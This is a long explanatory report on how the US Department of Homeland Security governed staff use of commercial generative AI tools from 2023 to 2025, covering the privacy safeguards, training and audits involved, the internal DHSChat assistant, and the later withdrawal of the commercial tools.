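# DHS policy on commercial generative AI tools and the internal DHSChat system

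## The 2023 memo that allowed ChatGPT, Claude and Bing Chat

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for border control, immigration, airport security, disaster relief and the cybersecurity of civilian government agencies. In October 2023 it allowed its staff to use ChatGPT and several other public AI tools at work, as long as they entered only information that was already public. It launched its own chatbot, DHSChat, in December 2024 and withdrew its approval of the public tools in May 2025.

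ChatGPT, Claude and Bing Chat are generative AI systems, which produce text, images, code or other content in response to a prompt typed by the user. The 2023 memo covered commercial tools, meaning generative AI products that the general public can use or buy. It did not cover software that a company builds or customises for the government.

DHS had about 260,000 personnel in 2023, according to a speech by then-Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas reported by Kasperowicz (2023) for Fox News. Most work in agencies that DHS calls components. These include Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the Transportation Security Administration, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), the Coast Guard, the Secret Service and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) (DHS, *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case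 Inventory*, 2025). Headquarters, which sets policy for the whole department, had roughly 19,000 staff, according to Boyce (2024) in *DHS’s Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*.

Mayorkas created an AI Task Force in April 2023. According to MeriTalk's *DHS Chief Sets AI Task Force to Evaluate Repercussions*, it was to look at detecting fentanyl shipments, investigating child sexual exploitation, securing supply chains and the effects of AI on critical infrastructure, along with the harms and possible uses of generative AI. Most of this work had little to do with office chatbots. In a letter to Mayorkas published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a subcommittee worried that the task force would further complicate an already fragmented federal approach to AI.

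Eric Hysen, the department's Chief Information Officer (CIO), was one of the task force's two chairs. HSToday reported that the other was Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology. In September 2023, DHS announced that Mayorkas had also made Hysen the department's first chief AI officer, responsible for promoting AI innovation and safety. Hysen stayed on as CIO and held both roles when he signed the October memo.

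### Why other agencies blocked chatbots

A public chatbot runs on its vendor's computers, so whatever an employee types into it leaves the agency's network. Depending on the terms of service, the vendor may keep the text, let its staff review it or use it to train later models. An employee who pastes in a draft contract to have it shortened has given that contract to an outside company, and the agency has no sure way of getting it back.

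Several agencies had responded by barring the tools. The Environmental Protection Agency blocked ChatGPT in May 2023, and Federal News Network quoted its warning to staff about data breaches, identity theft, financial fraud and "inadvertent release of privileged information". In late September the Space Force told its personnel to stop using such tools on government computers until they had formal approval. The Space Force memo gave "data aggregation risks" as the reason, according to Reuters' *US Space Force pauses use of AI tools like ChatGPT*. In security work, aggregation usually means that individually harmless pieces of information can reveal something sensitive when combined.

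The Agriculture Department was stricter than most agencies. It rated the risk of ChatGPT as "high" and in October 2023 prohibited employees and contractors from using generative AI in their official work or on government equipment, according to *How risky is ChatGPT?*, a survey of agency policies by the federal technology news site FedScoop. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disputed the relevance of a vulnerability that the department had cited. The DHS memo did not end the blocks at other agencies. In early 2024, FedScoop's *More federal agencies join in temporarily blocking or banning ChatGPT* reported blocks at the Department of Energy, which made exceptions for particular needs, and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

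DHS approved particular tools and told its staff to try them, while the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles buildings and purchasing for the rest of the government, blocked public chatbots on its network by default. A letter that GSA's CIO signed on June 9, 2023, and that Federal News Network obtained, allowed exceptions for research and for non-sensitive uses with data already in the public domain. Staff had to file a request describing what they planned to do. As at DHS, there were limits on what information they could enter, and GSA's ruled out work products, emails, other non-public data and code from the agency's own repository.

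### What the memo allowed

DHS's playbook on generative AI for the public sector (DHS, 2025) lists the memo as Policy Statement 139-07, "Use of Commercial Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools". The previous statement, 139-06, set out general principles in September 2023, including a commitment not to build AI systems that make or support decisions based on inappropriate consideration of race, religion or nationality. The October memo covered only commercial generative AI tools. Hysen said AI was too broad a field for a single rule, so DHS was issuing guidance technology by technology.

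FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance* is the fullest press account of the memo. Hysen wrote in the memo that DHS must "enable and encourage DHS personnel to responsibly use commercial products", citing the technology's benefits and the need to keep adapting to "the future of work". In an interview, he said Secretary Mayorkas had started using ChatGPT in his private life soon after its release and kept asking how the department could benefit. Hysen said DHS deals with more members of the public each day than any other federal agency and its workload was growing. Mayorkas saw AI as a way for officers to spend less time on routine paperwork and more on security.

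That last argument fits the memo badly. The CIO's office was to keep a list of conditionally approved tools "for use on open-source information only", meaning information that is already publicly available. An officer's routine paperwork is mostly about particular travellers, detainees or applicants, and hardly any of it is public. The memo could therefore help people who write briefings and summarise reports much more than an officer finishing an arrest report.

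The limit excluded all non-public information, most of which is not secret in the usual sense. It applied to classified material, but also to ordinary internal emails and to controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified material that law or policy requires the government to protect (an older marking for similar material is "for official use only"). The State Department was less strict and let its staff use generative AI tools with unclassified information, according to FedScoop's survey.

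Alongside the list, Hysen announced that DHS would write new requirements for these tools into its IT and cybersecurity policies. MeriTalk, another site that covers government technology, set out the rules that applied in the meantime:

- Staff had to get their supervisor's approval before using a tool.
- They had to complete training on the responsible use of AI, as well as the department's annual courses on privacy and cybersecurity.
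- They had to protect the department's data and personally identifiable information (PII), which is information that can identify a particular person.

The rule on PII added to the open-source limit. For example, a newspaper article that names a crime victim is public but contains PII. The open-source limit alone would have allowed an employee to paste the article into ChatGPT, but the duty to protect PII was a reason to remove the name first or not paste it at all.

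In the memo, Hysen wrote that appropriate uses "could include" first drafts that a human would then review, research on open-source information, and preparing briefing materials, meetings and events. He added that he had "personally found these tools valuable" for such work, and he asked employees to find other uses and share them. DHS's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), an archived version of the public list of AI applications that each federal agency must publish, uses slightly firmer wording, listing the same uses as "approved applications". It also has separate entries for generating images and code, both permitted in day-to-day work.

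### How a tool got onto the list

The list included ChatGPT; Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine; Claude 2, Anthropic's chatbot; and DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Grammarly, a writing assistant, was also approved, although FedScoop counted only the other four in its survey.

DHS examined each product individually, in what it called the Gen AI Tool Conditional Approval Process. MeriTalk reported that the process had four steps. It did not list them, but it did give the factors that the department weighed:

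- the potential uses of the tool
- privacy, civil rights, civil liberties and other legal issues
- security
- the vendor's terms of service

Terms of service determine whether the vendor may store a prompt, who may see it and whether it can be used as training data. Consumer terms can also contain promises that a federal agency cannot lawfully make, such as an open-ended commitment to cover the vendor's legal costs. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security employees expressing ‘good interest’ in using public generative AI tools*, Hysen said that DHS had been working with the companies on terms suitable for government use, and on what the companies could pass on from other large customers. DHS had already conditionally approved the tools by then, so staff may well have begun using them before those talks were finished.

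In its privacy impact assessment of the tools, a published analysis of privacy risks and how an agency addresses them, DHS (2023) named the Science and Technology Directorate, the Privacy Office, the Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties and the Office of the General Counsel as partners of the CIO's office in the department's work on responsible AI. According to MeriTalk's account of the assessment, the conditional approval was also provisional, because the Privacy Office would consider during this first stage whether the tools needed further rules.

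It is harder to judge how well the process worked. The department's inspector general later audited its management of AI. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* reports that the auditors found a framework for checking the accuracy, security and privacy of commercial tools but thought the oversight around it was insufficient. The article mentions no tool that DHS should have rejected.

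### Preparing a public briefing under the rules

Suppose a FEMA employee has to prepare a public briefing on flood risk in a river town. She has her supervisor's approval and has done the training.

She can ask Claude 2 to summarise published flood studies, news coverage and the guidance on FEMA's website. All of that is open-source information, and research is one of the uses Hysen recommended. She can have ChatGPT turn the summary into an outline and a first draft of her remarks. She must check the draft herself, since a chatbot can get a figure wrong or invent a source. She can use DALL-E 2 to make a picture for the title slide.

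The rules don't let her enter non-public information from her own files into commercial AI tools. An internal estimate of how many homes the next flood would damage is non-public, so she has to add that number by hand. The same applies to a colleague's email about which questions the mayor is likely to ask. Letters from residents pose an additional problem because they also contain names and addresses.

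If FEMA plans to announce a new grant at the briefing, the grant is non-public until it is announced, and she cannot ask a chatbot to polish that paragraph before then. Once she has typed the internal estimate into her draft, she cannot use the tools, including Grammarly, on any part of the document unless she takes the number out.

Limiting prompts to open-source information also leaves a gap, because the prompts themselves can reveal what an employee is interested in. A vendor that receives several questions about one levee can infer that someone at FEMA is interested in it, even if every fact in the questions is public. This hardly matters for a flood briefing, but it could matter a good deal for an ICE investigator, and it is similar to the aggregation problem that worried the Space Force.

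### The memo and the White House order

Press reports presented the memo as a result of President Biden's executive order on AI. MeriTalk wrote that DHS had developed its new policies "in response to" the order and to a draft memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to carry out such orders. FedScoop, paraphrasing Hysen, reported that DHS had used both documents to develop the policy.

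Hysen signed the memo on October 24, 2023, six days before Biden signed the order and before the OMB draft that followed it. Confusion about which came first probably arose because DHS did not post the memo on its website until November, when people in federal technology were widely discussing the order.

Hysen gave a more believable explanation in the same FedScoop article. He said that a document as comprehensive as the order had been "in the works for quite a while" and that many parts of DHS had been working on it with the White House, so the department was "anticipating some of the requirements". DHS may have seen drafts, in which case "response" is loose wording more than a mistake.

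The two documents agree on the main point. According to FedScoop's survey, the order discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright and encouraged them to limit access where necessary and write guidelines for particular uses, roughly as Hysen had done six days earlier. DHS was also ahead on staffing. Hysen had been its chief AI officer since September, while the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave OMB 150 days to issue guidance requiring each agency to name one within 60 days of that guidance.

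## Training, privacy safeguards and staff use of the commercial tools

In late 2023, an employee who wanted to use ChatGPT or another conditionally approved tool first asked a manager for permission and then attended a training session on generative AI. DHS was holding the sessions weekly then, according to FedScoop's interview with Hysen. Staff had to complete the training before using any of the tools and retake it each year.

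The memo also required two annual courses, "Protecting Personally Identifiable Information" and "Cybersecurity Awareness". Neither was specific to AI, and many employees would already have taken both that year.

The last requirement was that each employee accept the Rules of Behavior, which set the conditions of use. DHS wrote a separate set for generative AI, which applied in addition to its general Rules of Behavior, its privacy policy and federal law. Biometric Update reports that staff had to sign the generative AI rules. Signing does not train employees, but it makes it hard for someone who pastes a detainee's file into Claude to argue that nobody had warned against it.

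The training covered how to handle a tool's output, according to MeriTalk's account of the department's privacy impact assessment. To follow the memo's limit on prompts, employees also had to recognise non-public information. Classified documents carry markings and CUI is supposed to, but a colleague's email or a half-finished budget often has none, so the employee has to work out whether DHS has already released the information in it.

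### The privacy impact assessment

The assessment, DHS/ALL/PIA-097, is dated November 19, 2023, 26 days after Hysen signed the memo encouraging staff to use the tools. Dave Larrimore, the department's chief technology officer, set out the risks. Hysen signed both documents, but Mason Clutter, the chief privacy officer, also signed the assessment, giving the privacy office a role in it.

DHS limited the assessment to commercially available tools that it had not procured for a specific mission. A translation system bought for immigration casework, for example, would need its own analysis. The assessment covers more than a dozen privacy risks and the department's measures against them. MeriTalk describes two of the risks in detail, and DHS relied heavily on training to address both.

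One risk was that staff would mishandle PII in a tool's output. DHS rated this risk "partially mitigated" because it required staff to learn how to handle output and to follow the Rules of Behavior.

An answer can contain PII even if the employee typed none. Suppose a Transportation Security Administration employee asks ChatGPT to summarise news coverage of smuggling at airports. The answer names several defendants and gives one of them a charge that he never faced. If she copies the answer into a briefing, DHS then holds a document that falsely accuses him.

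"Partially mitigated" seems a fair rating. A course can teach her to notice the names, ask whether the briefing needs them and check the charges against the original articles, but the chatbot can still produce names and invent charges. Training also helps less with invented charges than with names, because a false charge looks just like a true one until somebody checks it.

The other risk was that DHS would not have sufficient training for each approved tool. DHS rated this risk as mitigated because every user had to take the annual generative AI training before starting, the department would keep reviewing and updating the course, and it "may also establish tool-specific training" if it found that necessary.

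This rating is harder to accept because the risk concerned training for each tool, and DHS answered it with one general course and the possibility of more. The approved tools work differently. With ChatGPT, an employee decides what to paste in. Grammarly can check text while the user is writing it, so someone could send it non-public information without deciding to. DALL-E 2 makes pictures, which raises questions about realistic images of people that a lesson on drafting memos might not cover.

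Making the course compulsory guarantees only attendance. To find out whether the training was sufficient, DHS would have needed to test what staff remembered or review how they used the tools afterwards.

A more general weakness of relying on training is that staff have to apply it every time they type a prompt, including at the end of a long shift. A filter that blocks anything resembling a Social Security number would catch some of the mistakes made by well-trained but tired employees. It would not recognise an unannounced grant, so staff would still need the training. MeriTalk's account of the assessment mentions no such filter.

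DHS wrote in the assessment that the CIO's office would work with the privacy, civil rights and legal offices to monitor how staff used the tools and what the tools produced, including biased, discriminatory or privacy-sensitive output. The Privacy Office would also help develop a way to adapt ordinary privacy checks to what DHS called "large-scale and ever changing and learning technology".

Ordinary privacy checks are poorly suited to commercial AI tools. A privacy impact assessment usually describes a system that the agency runs or has bought, and the agency can update the document when it changes the system. But the vendor of a public chatbot can replace the model or change its settings without asking DHS.

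The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at 12 agencies for its 2025 report *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*. Officials at ten of them, including DHS, said that existing federal policy might not account for generative AI or could hinder its adoption.

### How many employees used the tools

There is little evidence of how many staff used the commercial tools. In late 2023, Hysen told FedScoop that there was "good interest" among staff and "clear demand" for tools like ChatGPT and Claude 2. He suggested summarising events and producing visuals as possible uses. His comments cover only the demand for the tools in the first weeks.

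Hysen also said that DHS was not tracking how much employees used each tool, which fits poorly with the plan to observe how staff used them. The department could still have learned something from surveys or from talking to users, but without figures for each product it would have struggled to tell which tools were worth keeping on the list, or whom to contact if a vendor had a data breach.

The only figure for users comes from Boyce's December 2024 announcement of DHSChat. Boyce, who directed the department's AI Corps, wrote that "thousands of employees" had completed training and were using the tools in their jobs.

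If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000, that is roughly 1 to 4 percent of the about 260,000 people who worked for DHS. The share is small, but many DHS employees screen luggage, patrol the border or crew ships, and have little use for a chatbot that accepts only public information.

Boyce's sentence also combines employees who took the training with those who actively used the tools. Some will have taken the training and never opened ChatGPT again, while others may have used it every day. DHS could probably count trained employees from its training records. Active users are harder to count, and the statement includes no information about how often anyone used the tools. It also leaves out employees who used a chatbot without permission, for instance on their own phones.

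The archived version of the AI use case inventory published by DHS has one entry each for commercial text, image and code generation. It puts the text and image entries in the "Operation and Maintenance" stage, meaning that the tools were in regular use and no longer on trial. The inventory does not show how many employees used the tools, because a single entry covers every chatbot and everyone who used one.

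The code entry describes tools that turn plain-language requests into usable code in many programming languages. Under the open-source limit, a DHS programmer could ask for a general script to sort a spreadsheet, but could not paste in the department's own unpublished code to have it fixed. Fixing existing code is a large part of most programmers' work, so the permission was probably less useful to them than the entry suggests.

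GAO used these inventories to count how many applications of generative AI each agency had:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| DHS generative AI use cases | 5 | 36 |
| All DHS AI use cases | 41 | 183 |
| Generative AI use cases at 11 agencies, including DHS | 32 | 282 |

In the definition GAO used, a use case is a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work. The sevenfold rise at DHS is therefore a rise in the number of such scenarios, and it does not show how many more employees were using ChatGPT. If GAO counted the three entries for commercial tools in 2023, they made up more than half of that year's total, and additional users of those tools would not have increased it.

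Much of the growth came from other kinds of software. GAO's examples from DHS include a coding assistant at Customs and Border Protection and a document translation system that US Citizenship and Immigration Services was still developing. The 282 generative AI use cases that the 11 agencies reported for 2024 include 159 that were still in planning, acquisition or development.

The two years may not be comparable either. DHS (2025) described its 2024 list as "a broader inventory", so some of the increase could come from reporting more of what the department was already doing. The earlier lists also contained errors. GAO (2024) found that DHS did not verify whether the entries in its inventory were really AI, and concluded that one of the two cybersecurity entries was not.

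### What the inspector general found

On January 30, 2025, the DHS inspector general issued OIG-25-10, an audit of how the department governed its use of AI, from face recognition to chatbots. The findings most relevant to the commercial tools concern the Privacy Office, which was supposed to oversee them.

The auditors looked at privacy compliance reviews, in which the Privacy Office checks whether a technology follows applicable laws and policies. An impact assessment describes the risks and the promised safeguards, and a compliance review can show whether those safeguards are working. According to Biometric Update, the Privacy Office had no formal process for identifying these reviews, prioritizing them or ensuring they were completed. An internal check in 2024 had found several incomplete reviews, including some related to generative AI tools.

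Biometric Update does not name the tools, so the reviews may have concerned the commercial products, the department's own generative AI pilot projects or both. If they included the commercial products, DHS had rated the training risk as mitigated in 2023 but had still not completed the review that could have tested that rating.

The auditors also warned that weak controls made it more likely that reviews of AI "will not be completed in the future when needed" (Nextgov, *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds*, 2025).

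The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties was in a similar position, having drafted but not finalised a framework for assessing the risks of AI, including discrimination and bias. DHS had promised in the privacy assessment to watch for biased output, which would have been partly this office's job. The auditors attributed the weak monitoring at both offices to a lack of resources.

The audit is another reason for caution about the inventory counts, because late entries can make an old application look like new growth. DHS had documented 13 AI use cases at least a year after it should have reported them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. The article does not identify those use cases.

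The same article criticizes the approval process for commercial tools more harshly, saying that it lacked rigorous evaluation criteria and that DHS relied on vendors' assessments of their own products. It is unclear whether the auditors found this or the outlet concluded it. Biometric Update's fuller article on the audit does not mention vendors' assessments, so that claim needs better support.

The inspector general made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with all of them, as ExecutiveGov's *Audit Flags DHS for Insufficient Governance of AI Use* reports. Several would have helped with the problems described above:

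- The Privacy Office should formally track the compliance reviews that it has to do, and develop a method for choosing which optional ones to do first.
- The civil rights office should finish its framework and have enough resources for continuing oversight.
- DHS should reconsider its staff training and its resources for overseeing AI.
- Components should follow the department's process for identifying, assessing and tracking AI use cases.

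DHS agreed to the audit's 20 recommendations, but it is unclear how many it has since carried out. It had little time to carry out any that applied to the commercial tools, because it withdrew its approval of those tools in May 2025, less than four months after the audit.

The Privacy Office's formal role in overseeing AI has since narrowed. Wilkinson (2026) reported for FedScoop, in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, that a revised DHS directive on AI took effect in September 2026. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, and must now ensure that it "complies" with them. The directive also lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that the officer can do this without independent review by the privacy or civil rights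 offices.

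## DHSChat, the department's internal assistant

On December 17, 2024, DHS opened its own chatbot, DHSChat, to the roughly 19,000 employees at headquarters and to pilot users in ten components. Staff could use it with non-public information, which the 2023 memo had barred from ChatGPT and the other commercial tools. Mayorkas said it would help them "draft vital reports, summarize critical information, develop new software" and handle administrative work, according to Government Executive's *DHS launches internal GenAI chatbot to leverage non-public data*.

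He credited the AI Corps with helping to build it quickly. DHS had begun recruiting for this group of technologists in February 2024, with a target of 50 people, and modelled it on the US Digital Service, a White House team that brought engineers into government. Boyce, the AI Corps' first director, had previously worked at OMB, according to ExecutiveGov. DHS had hired 39 people by the launch, according to Axios' *Mayorkas unveils new chatbot for Homeland Security staff*.

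DHSChat was one of 20 AI projects led by the Corps, according to HSToday's *DHS Launches DHSChat*. The Corps had about two people per project, so other offices probably did much of the work. Boyce wrote that cloud, cybersecurity, privacy and civil rights experts from across the department had contributed.

DHS had already run three generative AI pilots. US Citizenship and Immigration Services used the technology to train officers, Homeland Security Investigations used it to support criminal investigations, and FEMA used it to help draft plans for reducing disaster damage. FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* reports that DHS called all three successful, although FEMA mainly concluded that users needed to understand AI better and that the agency should get feedback from communities first.

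The commercial tools were a closer precedent for a general office assistant. DHS teams had used them to simplify messages about grant programs. HSToday reports that this increased efficiency by 25 to 50 percent, but does not explain how the gain was measured. Messages to grant applicants are also well suited to these tools, because much of the underlying information is already public.

### How DHSChat works

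DHS built the interface that employees see, but FedScoop reported at the launch that the language models behind it were external. The interface reaches them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. In outline, an exchange works like this:

1. The employee logs in and accepts the Rules of Behavior. Coast Guard members log in with a Common Access Card, the military's smart ID card.
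2. She types a prompt and can upload documents for the chatbot to work with.
3. The interface sends the prompt, with text from the documents, to a language model through the API.
4. The model generates an answer, and the interface displays it. She can save the conversation or share the workspace with colleagues.

DHS says that the data does not train the models. A model processes an uploaded report to summarise it, but without training on the report, it does not retain it in its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. It therefore cannot repeat a passage months later to somebody outside DHS. A promise not to train on data does not rule out storing it, since a provider could in principle keep logs of prompts without using them for training.

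Boyce described DHSChat as operating in a closed, secure environment. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* reports that DHS has configured it to keep users' inputs from leaving federal networks. This is hard to reconcile with the use of external models, unless "external" refers only to who made them. A company's model can run in cloud space reserved for the government, which would keep prompts off the company's ordinary servers. This is the most likely arrangement, but the launch coverage does not establish where the models run.

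The coverage does not name the models either. Boyce compared DHSChat's capabilities with those of ChatGPT, but that does not mean it uses an OpenAI model. Some other agencies have disclosed more about their tools. The State Department's StateChat uses Palantir and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and GSA's staff can choose among several models, including ones from Meta and Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *Customs and Border Protection taps ‘chatCBP’ to assist workforce*.

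DHS avoided the expense of training its own models by using outside ones. That probably mattered, because DHS was one of eight agencies that told GAO they had trouble getting the technical resources for generative AI.

### Risks that remain

The design addresses the main reason agencies had blocked ChatGPT, but it does much less to prevent false answers. A chatbot on a secure network can still invent a court case. DHS officials were among those who told GAO that generative AI can produce biased output or plausible falsehoods.

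Kathy Murray, a writer for the Coast Guard's news site MyCG, told staff in *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (2025) to check all generative AI output for fabricated facts, misread context, faulty deductions, code that does not work and citations that do not exist. She reminded them that they were "ultimately responsible" for anything they made with the tools.

Checking DHSChat's answers can also be harder than it was with the commercial tools. An employee who asks ChatGPT about a published flood study can compare the answer with the study and with press coverage of it. If she asks DHSChat to summarise a 200-page case file, she may have to read the file to find out whether the summary omits something important, which would use up most of the time she hoped to save.

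Information in DHSChat can still reach the wrong people inside the department, even though the network is closed. Users can share a workspace with up to ten colleagues, one of whom may have no reason to see a law enforcement document uploaded there. Combining information is also a risk. Defense Department officials told GAO that a model could produce something classified from unclassified training data. An employee who uploads 20 internal documents and asks for a combined summary could create the same problem on a smaller scale.

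### What information staff may enter

Published accounts of the data rules differ. At the launch, Axios reported what DHS meant to keep out of the chatbot. In June 2025, Murray wrote that Coast Guard staff could enter "CUI (no special designations)", material marked "for official use only", PII, law enforcement sensitive material, and Sensitive Security Information, which mostly concerns transport security, such as airport screening procedures.

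| Type of information | Axios, December 2024 | Murray, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Classified information | Excluded | Not on the list |
| Social Security numbers and medical records | Excluded | PII allowed, with no exception mentioned |
| Personal information about refugees, asylum seekers and people seeking relief under the Violence Against Women Act | Excluded | PII allowed, but CUI with special designations is not on the list |
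| Especially sensitive information about critical infrastructure | Excluded | CUI with special designations is not on the list |
| Law enforcement sensitive material | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Sensitive Security Information | Not mentioned | Allowed |

Most of the differences between the two accounts are only apparent. Axios listed exclusions and Murray listed permissions, so a category that appears in only one account has not necessarily changed status. The phrase "no special designations" probably also covers several of the exclusions. Federal rules give information about asylum applicants and people seeking relief under the Violence Against Women Act more confidentiality than ordinary personal information, and some information about critical infrastructure has its own protected category.

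Social Security numbers and medical records are harder to explain because both are plainly PII, which Murray listed without exception. DHS may have relaxed the rule between December and June, or Murray may have left out an exception to keep her article short. The second explanation seems more likely, because she did not present the list as a change and she told staff to read the Rules of Behavior carefully, since acceptable uses differed between tools. An employee with a medical file would have been wise to assume the stricter limit still applied.

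It is also unclear how DHS enforces the limits. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Guide to USCG-Authorized Generative AI Tools* says DHSChat blocks "inappropriate content", but that may mean offensive material and not a pasted Social Security number. If there is no filter for such numbers, DHS depends on its staff to recognise forbidden data, as it did with the commercial tools.

Even on the stricter reading, staff could do far more with DHSChat than with the public chatbots. The FEMA employee preparing a flood briefing could, if she had access, give it the unpublished damage estimate and her colleague's email about the mayor. Under the list that the Coast Guard received, she could also have it sort residents' letters by topic without removing names and addresses, though it is unclear whether she could include a letter describing someone's illness. Mayorkas had hoped that AI would relieve officers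 of routine paperwork, which first became realistic when DHSChat was allowed to handle law enforcement sensitive material.

### Spread and training

DHS released DHSChat five weeks before a change of administration. Mayorkas told Axios that he hoped his successors would keep the AI projects, and said the chatbot was at an early stage and surely had flaws. The new leadership kept DHSChat, and in May 2025 told staff to use internal tools instead of commercial ones.

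By June 25, 2025, everyone in the Coast Guard could use DHSChat. The next day, the Coast Guard offered a Microsoft Teams session called "Best Practices & Overcoming Your Roadblocks with DHSChat", and it planned more for July. Murray described this training as optional. DHS had required a course for ChatGPT, which could take only public information. It is odd, then, that Coast Guard members could apparently put law enforcement material into DHSChat after accepting the Rules of Behavior. They may have had other required training on handling such material, but that would not have taught them how a chatbot makes mistakes.

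DHS does not appear to have published the number of people who use DHSChat. Boyce wrote at the launch that "thousands of employees" would be able to use generative AI with non-public data, which refers to access rather than actual use. Any later usage figures would be hard to interpret, because employees who wanted a chatbot had few alternatives once DHS had withdrawn the commercial tools. A rise in users would therefore not show that staff liked DHSChat.

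Better evidence suggests that DHSChat is still running. A U.S. Coast Guard message citing documents from December 2025 listed it as an approved tool. When DHS updated its AI use case inventory in July 2026, it retired four applications and deleted another. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* identified the five, and DHSChat was not among them. The same month, MyCG's *AI tools update* (2026) announced which tools Coast Guard members could use and offered video lessons for beginners.

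By then, MyCG recommended DHSChat, Microsoft's Copilot Chat or GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's AI platform, for sensitive or law enforcement data. In June 2025, DHSChat had been the only one of the Coast Guard's three approved tools that could take law enforcement sensitive material. MyCG also suggested Copilot for routine work in Teams and Google's Gemini, which is available on GenAI.mil, for deeper research.

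Boyce wrote in 2024 that DHS hoped to create "a secure internal knowledge hub" where staff could ask about the department's policies, data and other internal information. Employees can upload only documents they already have, but with a hub they could ask which travel rule applies to them without knowing which manual contains it. DHS does not appear to have announced the hub's completion.

### Other government chatbots

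Some components have worked on similar features themselves. Customs and Border Protection built its own assistant, chatCBP. On May 13, 2025, the agency's chief technology officer said chatCBP would go into production the following week. It can use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency needed more control over model development, monitoring, data management and security than DHSChat offered. The agency would not name the model, citing security.

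The Coast Guard is also developing an assistant, Ask Hamilton, that draws on the service's databases and records. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in January that the service planned to turn the prototype into a full production system that year. In July, MyCG still listed it as coming soon and said it would be able to fill in forms and update records.

The Coast Guard is a military service as well as a DHS component, so its members could also use two chatbots from the armed forces. The Army owns CamoGPT, and the Air Force owned NIPRGPT. Coast Guard members had access to both for some time before they got DHSChat, and both offered document uploads and shared workspaces. The Coast Guard's guide allowed CUI and "for official use only" material in the two military chatbots. It did not list PII or law enforcement sensitive material for them, as it did for DHSChat.

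After the Defense Department launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini in December 2025, the Air Force announced that it would phase out NIPRGPT, while the Army kept CamoGPT as a research and development platform, DefenseScoop reported in January 2026. DHS could face the same choice about DHSChat if it finds that buying a government version of a commercial product is cheaper than maintaining its own interface.

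ICE is planning a platform called STELLA (Secure Technology Environment for Large Language Agents), which would let developers build, test and deploy AI applications in ICE's own cloud, with access to language models, logging and security checks. This is more ambitious than a chatbot like DHSChat, despite the platform's name in the AI use case inventory, "ICE Enterprise AI Assistant".

ICE had expected to first release STELLA in summer 2026, but the July inventory still listed it as pre-deployment. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*, asked ICE about STELLA's accuracy, the companies involved and the ICE data used to train it. ICE replied in September that "the architecture and models to be used are still being finalized".

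## The 2025 withdrawal of commercial tools and the CISA exception

In May 2025 Antoine McCord, by then the department's CIO, withdrew the permission that Hysen had given in 2023. He revoked the approvals of ChatGPT, Claude and the other commercial tools, restricted access to them and ordered staff to cancel any subscriptions. DHS also removed the training courses for these tools. Staff were to use internal tools such as DHSChat instead.

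The 2023 policy had outlasted the change of administration by several months. The U.S. Coast Guard's *ALCOAST 103/25* (2025), a March service-wide message on data and AI, still cited it.

McCord justified the withdrawal by saying the old guidance was outdated and too narrow. Both criticisms are fair, since the approved list named Claude 2 and DALL-E 2, which their makers had since replaced with newer models, and the guidance did not cover internal chatbots. But DHS could have fixed both problems by updating the list and writing broader rules. Neither problem explains why staff had to stop using the tools on public information, which they had been allowed to do for about 19 months.

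TechRepublic reports more specifically that DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees over concerns that outside systems could retain or reuse sensitive information. Hysen knew about that risk in 2023 and dealt with it by limiting prompts to public information. The main difference in 2025 was that DHS had its own chatbot, so it lost less by blocking the others. The inspector general's January criticism of DHS oversight may also have contributed, but that is a guess.

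The U.S. Coast Guard guide to authorised tools lists a policy assistant in DHSChat that answers questions about presidential executive orders. It does not list image generation for DHSChat or the two military chatbots, so an employee who had used DALL-E 2 for title slides was left with no obvious substitute.

### What counted as a commercial tool

McCord defined commercial tools as generative AI products available to the general public. His definition left out systems that a company customises for an agency or builds specifically for the government.

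The ban therefore depended on the product, not the company or model behind it. The public version of ChatGPT was a commercial tool, but an OpenAI model inside a system customised for DHS was not. A ban on commercial models would have been awkward for DHS because DHSChat relies on external ones. ICE's planned STELLA platform also falls outside the definition. According to Wilkinson, ICE's cloud comes under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks the security of cloud services.

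Separating commercial tools from government-specific ones is sensible if the concern is where prompts go and who can keep them. It is less clear how much a vendor has to change a product before it stops being commercial. Many companies sell agencies a government edition that looks and works much like the ordinary one but has different hosting and contract terms. Such an edition is probably "government-specific", but an employee could not tell from the screen.

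### How the Coast Guard carried it out

The Coast Guard told its members about the ban on June 25, 2025, in the same MyCG article that introduced them to DHSChat. Murray wrote that they must "immediately stop using commercial GenAI tools for professional use" and cancel any subscriptions. She gave no reason beyond the new DHS policy, but noted that the three government replacements were free.

Some Coast Guard members had apparently been using tools without permission. Commander Jonathan White, who leads the service's cloud, data and AI branch, described a "rapid replacement of unauthorized solutions with authorized solutions" in DefenseScoop's *Coast Guard hustling to refine and scale genAI ‘Ask Hamilton’ prototype* (2026). He gave no figures, so this is the impression of someone whose job is to supply the authorised tools. White also said the government had gone back and forth on access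 to generative AI because of the risks.

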